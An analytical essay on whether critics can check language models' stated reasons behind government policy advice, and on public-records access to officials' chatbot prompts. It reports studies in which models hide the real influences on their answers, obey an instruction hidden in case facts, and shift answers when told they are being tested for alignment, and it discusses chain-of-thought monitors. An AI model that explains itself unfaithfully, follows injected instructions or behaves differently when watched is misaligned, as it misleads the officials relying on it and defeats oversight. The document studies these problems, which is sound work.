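For the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models, the replication could judge only summaries of the chain of thought. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong clues more often than most of the others but rarely mentioned them, whereas the older GPT-5 had been fairly open. That looks like a serious decline, but a summary can lose a mention that was in the original:

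measured rate = rate in the raw text × share of mentions that survive the summary

Outsiders can't tell whether a measured rate of 20% comes from a model that mentions the clue 20% of the time and a summariser that keeps every mention, or from a model that mentions it 80% of the time and a summariser that drops three mentions out of four. The gap in rates between correct and wrong clues is more reliable, because summarising should affect both in roughly the same way and the gap also appeared in the models whose full reasoning was visible.

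A low rate in summaries still matters to a critic who can see only summaries, but it reflects both the model and the summariser. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) proposes that anyone reporting such a result should state which text they examined and what access they had. It also distinguishes the claim that a chain of thought reports the real causes of an answer from the claim that it contains enough for a reader to detect a particular problem. People often confuse the two, but evidence for one doesn't establish the other.

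### Leaving something out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test mistakes incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. No short text could list everything that influenced a network with billions of weights, so a chain of thought can omit the hint and still report other real influences.

They tested this on small models that failed to mention the clue at least 80% of the time. When they replaced the chain of thought with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. So in those cases the chain of thought had helped produce the answer even though it never mentioned the clue. They also found signs that a clue can change the arguments the model writes in its chain of thought, and that those arguments then change the answer.

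Their other result is less persuasive. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the clue. For one model and the professor clue, this reached about 90% with 16 samples. But repetition makes even a rare event likely. If each chain has only a 13% chance of mentioning the clue, the chance that at least one of 16 does is:

1 − 0.87^16 = 89%

The 13% figure still applies to an official who reads one memo. Extra samples hardly helped with clues hidden in metadata or formatting. But the result does give critics an easy check if they can see the chains of thought. They can run the official's question 16 times, read every chain and look for influences that the original left out.

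The objection has some merit as a point about the word "faithful". It is less reassuring to a critic who wants to change the advice, because the influence left out of the model's stated reasons may be the one that decided the advice.

### Contradictions without planted clues

Hint tests are artificial, so in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where giving the same answer to both would be a contradiction.

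Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered that the Ajay River in India is not south of a salt flat in Argentina, because the two are in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often also said no, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered no 99% of the time to the first question and 63% of the time to the second. Each argument looks passable alone, but the model seems to lean towards "no" on this kind of question and produce a reason afterwards.

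The rates were far lower than in the hint tests. Of 4,834 pairs, the researchers classified 0.04% as unfaithful for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, 0.37% for R1 and 2.17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 were also the two models in Anthropic's hint test, where they did not mention the clue in 75% and 61% of cases.

These numbers don't conflict, because they are shares of different things. A hint test starts with cases in which the clue changed the answer and asks how many of the explanations are silent about it. Arcuschin and colleagues counted unfaithful pairs as a share of all the pairs they asked about. Young's data show how much this matters. Clues changed R1's answer in 41.2% of runs, and about 25.2% of those chains of thought didn't acknowledge the clue. As a share of all runs, that is:

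0.412 × 0.252 = 10%

That is still much more than 0.37%, partly because nobody had planted an influence in the pairs. The criteria were also strict, since accuracy had to differ by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions of a question, and the model had to generally lean towards yes or no on that type of question. A chain of thought that omits an influence too weak to produce such a contradiction passes the test, so the 0.04% does not mean that the other 99.96% of explanations were faithful.

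The hint-test figure is more relevant if an official has already put something persuasive into the question. The lower figures are reassuring about neutral factual questions. In either case, a critic with only one memo will have trouble checking the model's stated reasons. An earlier version of *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild is not Always Faithful* noted that a single response can't show whether a model is unfaithful or just wrong, and that the researchers could tell only by comparing answers to both questions.

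### Deleting one step at a time

Another kind of test changes the reasoning but not the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), researchers cut chains of thought short after each sentence and checked which answer the model then gave. If the answer stopped changing early, the model had probably chosen it before producing the rest of the reasoning.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, instead deleted single sentences and counted how often this changed the answer. They tested 16 models on up to six tasks. The table shows results for five of the models on two of the tasks: judging whether a film review is positive and solving school mathematics problems.

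| Model | Deletions that changed the answer: reviews | Deletions that changed the answer: mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

On medical questions, deleting a step from Claude Opus 4.6's written reasoning changed its answer less than 2% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative. In one example, the model wrote 11 steps to diagnose a man who had fallen ill after a heart procedure. Step 3 cited a blood test result that seemed to support the diagnosis, but the model would almost certainly have given the same answer without that step.

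That conclusion goes too far, because a doctor with four good reasons for a diagnosis would also keep it after losing one. Basu and Chakraborty reply that GPT-5.4's score of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 separate lines of reasoning, which is absurd for a film review. But by their own formula, 1,000 is the maximum. Two lines are enough, because if each supports the answer by itself, deleting any one sentence leaves the other line intact and the score is zero.

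Kimi-K2.5's results also show why a low score is hard to interpret. The model solved 96% of the mathematics problems when it wrote out its reasoning and 2% when it had to answer directly, so the reasoning clearly contributed to its answers. Yet deleting any one sentence almost never changed the answer, perhaps because the model can still see the question and may work out the missing step again. When developers hide a model's raw chain of thought, critics can delete sentences only from the visible reply, which is a further step away from whatever produced the answer.

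One side experiment may be more relevant to policy. It used short reviews with either a single cue or conflicting ones, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For three models with supposedly decorative reasoning, deletions changed the answer in 3% to 18% of cases with one cue and 28% to 35% with conflicting cues. Policy questions nearly always have considerations on both sides. A critic who refutes one consideration may therefore have a better chance of changing the recommendation than the results on film reviews and medical questions suggest, though short reviews written for an experiment are very different from a policy question such as whether to tax cigarettes.

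### When the model needs the working

The quiz clues were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested clues that a model had to work out in writing. It gave three models these clues with mathematics problems that were too hard for them. One clue was an email exchange in which the answer was four more than the solution to a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta. The answers were whole numbers and the problems were not multiple choice, so lucky guesses were very unlikely.

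In 21,272 runs where the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three in which the chain of thought plausibly hid what the model was doing. This is strong evidence, but it depends on a relaxed standard. METR accepted a chain of thought if it either mentioned the clue or showed the main steps from the clue to the answer. In one of METR's invented examples, the model attributes a multiplication to a dream but passes because it shows the calculation. The models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, even when the clue was difficult. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models follow clues, since they otherwise tended to ignore them.

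The relaxed standard is good enough for checking a sum, because the model's account of where the idea came from hardly matters. But the minister's promise can influence a model's advice without any calculation, much as the professor's opinion can. So the calculations in a chain of thought probably deserve more trust than its explanation of why one option is better than another.

METR also had a language model read the chains of thought, without seeing the clues, and guess which runs had used one. It identified 99.3% of those runs, even though many of the chains never mentioned a clue, and correctly cleared 96.2% of the runs that hadn't used one. With the same accuracy on 1,000 memos, 50 of which owed their recommendation to something improper, a department would catch nearly all 50 but also wrongly flag about 36 others. Real memos would be harder to classify, because METR's detector only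 had to distinguish a model solving a problem from one that had been given the answer, while a memo influenced by a promise can contain exactly the same arguments as one that wasn't.

### From quizzes to policy advice

Few researchers have tested stated reasons on policy, legal or strategic questions, and none seems to have run a hint test on full policy memos. The quiz results don't measure how often a model's stated reasons report what produced its policy advice.

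The main obstacle is that a policy question has no answer key and many things can influence the advice. In the earlier example with 100 runs of each version, 60 memos recommended the duty rise in the version that mentioned the minister's promise, compared with 45 in the version that didn't. Suppose 15 of the 60 owed their recommendation to the promise, and 12 of the 60 mention it. The rate of admission could be anywhere from zero, if none of those 12 are among the 15, to 80%, if all of them are. A researcher can't identify the 15 and so can't carry out the third step of the hint test. A promise may also be a good reason, since breaking one does political damage, whereas a professor's opinion can't change the right answer to a quiz question.

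In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide which candidates to interview, which loans to approve and which students to admit. A language model proposed factors that might affect these decisions, and for each one the researchers made two versions of each application that differed only in that factor. They reported a factor if it shifted the decisions but the chain of thought cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

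Every model had at least one such factor, usually with an effect of 2 to 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, or about 92 extra approvals in 2,500 applications. Only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped cited religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one and acceptable in the other. The writer of a policy memo can also use the same figure to support opposite conclusions, as the two advisers did with one duty calculation.

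These effects are small, and a factor left out of the stated reasons isn't necessarily improper. The method also needs hundreds or thousands of similar cases. A finance ministry setting a tobacco duty doesn't have that many, so critics would have to invent variations on its question.

In law, the stated reason for a verdict is usually a statute, a treaty article or an earlier case. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether models' verdicts depend on the legal authority. They gave seven models with downloadable weights the facts of a case, replaced the relevant authority with an unrelated one, and checked whether the verdict changed. The models named the right authority in 67% to 100% of their outputs. The verdict changed 30% to 77% of the time in questions about European human rights cases and US Supreme Court cases, and at most 22% of the time when the task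 was to pick out what an American court had decided.

Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is a poor sign that the verdict depends on it, but their evidence is weaker than it sounds. They tested each model on 30 human rights cases, chosen so that the court had found a violation of the original article in half. If the substituted article was not violated in any of the 30, a perfect model would change its verdict 50% of the time. In one such comparison, six models changed their verdicts between 31% and 59% of the time, and rewording the question without changing its meaning altered 14% to 23% of the verdicts in the five models tested. For the American decisions, the researchers replaced only the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text, from which a human lawyer might also have reached the same answer. They recognise part of the problem, and regard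 a sample in which the correct verdicts for the original and substituted articles always differ as the cleaner test.

In their other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, they hid an instruction in the case facts telling the model to find a violation, and presented it as a note from the court's registry. Five models complied 73% to 96% of the time. An official who attaches a lobbyist's submission to a question could unknowingly pass on a similar instruction.

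Asking a language model for reasons can change its advice. In an experiment on affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that asking models for a rationale before the answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of their choices. When an official asks for reasons only after receiving a recommendation, the model might have recommended something else if it had written the reasons first.

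The best strategic experiment shows what drove the models' answers but not how the models would have explained them. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of five factors, each either high or low: the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model judged every scenario ten times. Because the scenarios are balanced, a factor's effect is the average score when it is high minus the average when it is low. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models.

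Chupilkin then added one sentence telling the models they were being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and civilian deaths became the largest factor for 12 models. Testers should therefore avoid telling a model what the test is for. Chupilkin asked only for a score, so the study has no stated reasons to compare with these effects. If a model had explained its baseline score mainly by concern for civilians, critics could have checked that explanation against the data.

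A comparison like this doesn't need an answer key. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a similar standard, under which an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will answer related questions, and reports that models' explanations do help. For the tobacco memo, a critic could use two versions of each of five facts, including the elasticity and the minister's promise, and collect ten memos for each of the 32 combinations. The critic would ask the model to name the most important reason in each memo. With 160 memos for each version of a fact, the critic could estimate that fact's effect on the recommendation to within about 11 percentage points. If the model named the elasticity in most of the memos but the recommendation depended mainly on the promise, the critic would know that the stated reasons were usually wrong about what mattered most, even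 without knowing which memos the promise had changed.

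## Whether outside critics can obtain the record

To run that comparison, a critic needs the official's exact question and the version of the model that answered it. Journalists and plaintiffs have obtained officials' chatbot conversations in several places, usually through a records law or a lawsuit. Other officials have refused similar requests, and some conversations probably no longer exist.

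### What a critic would have to ask for

Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, lists 11 questions that the advocacy group Governing for Impact asked an American agency about a proposed rule. They include which AI product the agency used, what prompts staff typed, what output they received and how they checked it. To rerun the advice, a critic also needs several other things that a published model supplies in some form.

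| What the critic needs | With a published model | With a language model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that officials used it | The report names the model | Officials can leave it out |
| The version | Dated equations or code | The exact version, which the official may not have noted |
| Standing instructions | No real equivalent | The system prompt, held by the department or the company |
| The prompts | The parameter values | Somewhere in the official's account, unless deleted |
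| Source documents | The data | Attached files and anything the model found online |
| Rejected drafts | Earlier runs, seldom published | Earlier answers, seldom kept |
| The means to rerun it | The code and a computer | The same version, until the company withdraws it |

Published models have often not met the standard in the middle column, as with CovidSim's unpublished code. Rejected drafts matter more with a language model because another answer takes almost no effort to get. Suppose a model recommends the £1 duty rise only 30% of the time. An official who asks ten times has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of getting at least one memo in favour, and can show the minister only that memo. A critic who has the prompt and the same version of the model can ask repeatedly and find the 30% rate, which partly makes up for the missing drafts.

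Ascher quotes an existing American rule that an agency using a computer model "must explain the assumptions and methodology used in preparing the model". Ascher concedes that it isn't clear whether this covers every use of AI. A language model does the job of a computer model when it estimates the effect of a tax, but not when it shortens a paragraph. An agency using a commercial chatbot also couldn't fully comply, because nobody at the agency knows what assumptions the model picked up in training.

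### Who uses AI to make rules

The best-documented use of AI in American rulemaking is sorting public comments. A Bloomberg report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) describes a tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that judges whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalls that contractors used to do this work by photocopying comments, cutting them up and sorting the pieces.

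Other uses come closer to making policy. According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, the Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations to repeal and draft regulatory documents. The paper also describes a reported plan by the Department of Transportation to have Google's Gemini write proposed rules. FedScoop reports that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) heard a presentation on SweetREX, a tool meant to analyse all of HUD's regulations.

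Outsiders know about several of these tools because Congress requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI tools. But an inventory entry describes a tool, and a critic of a particular rule needs to know whether anyone used the tool on that rule. *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns* (Rodriguez, 2025) reports that lawyers who follow the environmental agencies had trouble finding out why, how and when the agencies used AI.

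### Dooling's argument

Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that challengers can be left without a case because agencies don't acknowledge using AI to write particular rules. Her abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). To claim in court that an agency misused AI, someone has to know which rule it used AI to write, and AI text can pass undetected. Judges also start from a presumption of regularity, meaning they assume officials did their jobs properly until someone gives them reason to doubt it.

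Dooling accepts that the public has never known who writes which parts of a regulation, and that lobbyists or contractors may have supplied some of the language. She thinks people could tolerate this as long as it was reasonable to assume that the agency controlled the writing.

The gap probably matters less for badly reasoned rules. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, expect courts to strike down a rule that ignores key evidence whether or not AI helped to write it. If the rule reads well, they expect judges not to ask about AI unless something else makes them suspicious. Dooling's argument therefore applies most strongly when the published reasons are respectable but played no part in the decision. A language model's stated reasons are also hardest to check in that situation.

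### What American agencies have to keep

Even when critics know that an agency used AI, they can obtain only the material the agency kept. On 21 August 2026 the National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, issued its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under the guidance, using an AI platform doesn't by itself create a federal record. Whether the material is a record depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it in a decision, circulating it or saving it in the agency's own systems.

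Suppose an American official used ChatGPT to write the tobacco memo. The guidance would seem to apply as follows:

- The memo is a record once the official saves it in the agency's system and uses it for official business.
- The prompt is probably a record if the official saved it there too and used it for more than personal convenience. Material that simply stays on ChatGPT's servers may not count.
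- Rejected drafts that nobody else saw are probably not records.
- ChatGPT itself is not a record, because the agency neither built it nor significantly modified it.

A prompt that counts as a record may still be only an "intermediary" record if its sole use was to create a later document, and the agency can destroy an intermediary record as soon as the later document exists. An agency could apparently follow these rules and keep only the memo. Under the guidance, however, agencies should also document how they form policy and make proper scrutiny by Congress possible, and an agency that took those aims seriously would keep the prompt.

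Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) reported that uses of commercial programs such as ChatGPT are probably not records. That goes further than the National Archives' guidance, which excludes the software but not necessarily what officials do with it.

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions. This is a good point, because a freedom of information request covers only records that exist. A court can order an agency to release a prompt it wrongly withheld, even years later, but a deleted prompt may be impossible to recover.

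Indiana has a broader rule for its own officials. The Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management* treats any AI interaction in the course of someone's job as a public record, even if it takes place through a personal account. At the federal level, two leading House Democrats are seeking records of the president's AI use, Dille (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*.

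### Releases and refusals

Steve Zansberg, a media lawyer, collected examples of requests for governments' AI conversations in an article excerpted in Reason's *Are the Government’s Conversations with AI Accessible Under Public Records Laws* (2026). Reporters in Washington State used the state's public records law to get ChatGPT conversations from two cities. They found that staff had used ChatGPT to draft policy documents and summarise public comments, and that half of a letter from the mayor of Bellingham came word for word from ChatGPT. The Texas Department of Transportation also released many conversations. But Colorado Springs refused to release its mayor's conversations, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development refused a federal records request for prompts.

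HUD withheld more than 100 documents about its use of AI to find regulations to change or eliminate. It relied mainly on the deliberative process privilege, which protects officials' discussions before a decision, and applied it to prompts and to what it called "deliberative AI input". Harper, who works on government secrecy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, found no legal precedent for this. Democracy Forward, which requested the documents, has also sued HUD and three other agencies for records. In January, the U.S. Office of Personnel Management (2026) and the other defendants denied its claims. The group reports that it is still waiting for a meaningful response to most of its requests.

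The dispute with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concerns a more basic document, the impact assessment that White House rules require an agency to complete before it deploys a "high-impact" AI tool. A tool is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's health, safety or rights. In March 2026 two campaign groups asked the EPA for records on AI in its chemical assessments, including the screening tools it had used for seven chemicals. According to the groups' account in PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026), the EPA found its AI inventory and its final impact assessments, withheld the assessments as deliberative, and found no records in 13 other categories. The groups appealed in September.

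The EPA could argue that even a final assessment is "deliberative" because staff wrote it to help someone decide whether to deploy the tool. That argument is weaker once the tool is in use, because its results then affect the public. The 13 empty categories may be the bigger problem. They could mean that the request was badly worded, that the search was poor or that the EPA never wrote these things down. Outsiders can't tell which, and if the documents don't exist, winning the appeal over the assessments won't produce them.

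### What Britain requires

Since 2024 the British government has required central departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. Departments use a form called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard to describe what the tool does, who is responsible for it, what data it uses and how staff oversee it. Departments were slow to comply, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025.

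These records address one of Dooling's complaints, since the public can learn from them that a tool exists and what it is for. They don't cover individual uses of a tool, so an official who used a general chatbot to draft one tobacco memo would probably not have to publish anything.

The 2025 *AQuA Book* asks British analysts to keep an assumptions log, which is closer to what a critic needs. A department that got an elasticity from a language model should have an entry for it, but the rules let the department decide whether to publish the log.

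The remaining route is a freedom of information request, which a journalist used to get the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. According to *Why a journalist could obtain a minister’s ChatGPT prompts*, an article by Tom Felle reposted on johansen.se, Kyle had used a government device to ask ChatGPT to draft a speech, explain complex policy and suggest podcasts to appear on. British law has an exemption for policy-making, much like the privilege HUD relied on, but a department that uses it must also weigh the public interest in release.

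### The case against releasing everything

Officials need to be able to try out bad ideas. An official who asks a chatbot for the strongest case against the minister's plan may be doing what a good adviser should, but would be less likely to ask if the question could appear in a newspaper. Some might switch to a private account, leaving critics with even less of the record. Felle also asks whether web searches would be disclosed next.

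Harper replies that the privilege exists to protect candid discussion among staff, and an official typing instructions into a chatbot isn't discussing anything with a colleague. That seems right for some prompts. A prompt that tells a model how to sort every regulation in a department works more like a rule, although a question asked out of curiosity resembles a rough note. Judge Young (2025) made a similar distinction in *Order on Motion to Complete the Administrative Record*, issued in a case about cancelled health research grants, when he added the government's termination forms to the record and remarked that "guidance" is not "deliberation". A workable compromise might protect exploratory questions but release any prompt whose output appeared in a published document or decided somebody's case.

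Security is a better reason to delay releasing the record than to keep it secret permanently. If an agency published the exact prompt it uses to sort comments, commenters could tailor their comments to it or hide instructions to the model in their text. The agency could avoid this by releasing the prompt after the comment period closes. Confidential source documents are harder to release, but the agency can at least list them.

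Companies regard their models and system prompts as trade secrets. Zansberg argues in *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition, 2026) that the public is entitled to the prompts, the training data and the programming behind a chatbot's answer. An agency that rents a chatbot doesn't have the training data or the programming, and critics could do little with them, since reading the training data would not reveal why a model recommended a tax rise. Critics would gain more from the exact name of the version, any instructions the agency added, and a contract that requires the company to keep that version available for a few years.

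Zansberg also expects high costs and poor retention to cause disputes. Storing text is cheap, but somebody has to read thousands of conversations and remove personal details before releasing them. This takes far less work if officials attach the relevant prompts to each document as they write it.

Outside critics would need disclosure even if the federal government banned all use of AI in rulemaking, because they could not otherwise tell whether agencies were obeying the ban. Public Citizen, a consumer group, favors such a ban, according to Skerry (2026).

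### Whether reviewers can keep pace

A complete record is useful only if somebody has time to examine it, and officials with language models can write more than before. According to *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026), the Department of Transportation wants to draft rules with AI and has 4,000 fewer employees, including over 100 fewer attorneys. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* reports that department officials expect people to do little more than monitor "AI-to-AI interactions", and that some staff fear becoming proofreaders.

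Critics can use language models too. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, thinks the models might be well suited to finding weaknesses in draft rules. Nobody seems to have measured whether language models help critics or officials more, and the answer probably depends on how long people take to check the output.

Language models could help critics find errors faster and still leave each rule less thoroughly checked, if agencies also use them to issue more rules. To take invented figures, suppose a campaign group has 200 hours to spend on a proposed rule and needs 20 hours to find and confirm each error by hand. It finds 10 errors. If a language model suggests 100 possible errors, a fifth of them real, and each takes two hours to check, the group finds 20 in the same time. But if the agency uses its own language model to issue four rules instead of one, the group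 has 50 hours for each and finds only five errors per rule.

Even if critics find more errors, the rule may not change. Jones and Ünel point out that agencies already mostly finish a rule before they invite comments, and that industry and interest groups comment mainly to preserve arguments for a later lawsuit. An agency that receives ten times as many comments can have AI summarise them and proceed with the rule as planned.

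Critics then need to check how the tool sorted the comments. Jonathan Walter, of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, warned at the panel covered by Government Executive that officials could tell a tool to ignore any comment that mentions race or gender. Readers of the finished rule might never notice. A note discussed in The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) recommends that agencies publish the prompts and methods they use on comments and audit the results regularly.

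With that material, outsiders could do much of the auditing cheaply. Say an agency receives 50,000 comments and publishes the label its tool gave each one. A critic reads 400 of them, chosen at random, and disagrees with 10% of the labels. The margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400) = 2.9 percentage points

So the tool mislabels between 7% and 13% of all the comments, by the critic's standard. Checking the sample takes less than seven hours at a minute per comment, and it would take no longer if there were a million comments in all. The critic would test Walter's fear by drawing a separate sample from the comments that mention race. If the agency publishes only a summary, the critic has to sort all 50,000 comments again to see whether the summary is fair.

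### What would settle the matter

Courts have begun to order prompts into the record. Critics would be in a much stronger position if courts did this routinely, or if an agency published an AI analysis that anyone could rerun.

Judge Young's order of June 2025 also allowed the plaintiffs' request headed "AI Use", so at least one court has told the government to add AI material to the record of a decision. In May 2026, in a lawsuit between an environmental group and Shell, a federal court in Connecticut ruled that the opposing side could obtain an expert witness's AI prompts. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Experts AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) notes that prompts can reveal the assumptions behind an analysis.

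The fullest record so far comes from a lawsuit over National Endowment for the Humanities grants. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of these grants, worth over $100 million, and scholars and writers sued. Evidence in the case showed how two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, had chosen which grants to cancel. They gave ChatGPT descriptions of the grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion), requesting a reply of under 120 characters. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that wanted to be "inclusive", and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because it concerned Black civil rights.

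In May 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) ruled that the cancellations violated the Constitution and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The government had argued that the exchange with ChatGPT merely provided context. As Ascher recounts, the court answered that DOGE had chosen the tool and written the prompt, so the classifications were the government's own. According to the law firm Sidley, the opinion relied extensively on the prompts and outputs.

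The plaintiffs could sue without knowing about ChatGPT, so Dooling's gap did not stop them. They had lost grants, had constitutional claims, and could question officials under oath. People who challenge an ordinary regulation usually get only the record the agency compiles. Young's order reflects this difference, because it denied the plaintiffs' request for metadata for now but left them free to seek it for claims beyond the usual review. The ruling came 13 months after the cancellations. The prompt was also unusually blunt, and one that asked for "projects with limited public benefit" might have led to similar cancellations without giving the plaintiffs such useful evidence.

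None of these rulings settles what the public can obtain outside a lawsuit over some other matter. When Zansberg wrote in September 2026, no court had published a decision on whether freedom of information laws cover officials' conversations with chatbots. HUD's refusal would be a good test because HUD claims the privilege for the prompts themselves.

No agency appears to have published an AI analysis of a policy that outsiders can rerun. The closest example is the plaintiffs' evidence in the grants case, which included a spreadsheet of the prompts, as Fortune (2026) reported. ACLS, one of the groups that sued, has put exhibits online, including lists of the grants to cancel and to keep. A critic can take a grant description, delete "at all" from the question and see whether a chatbot still flags the grant. Reproducing the original results would require the version of ChatGPT that DOGE used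 in early 2025.
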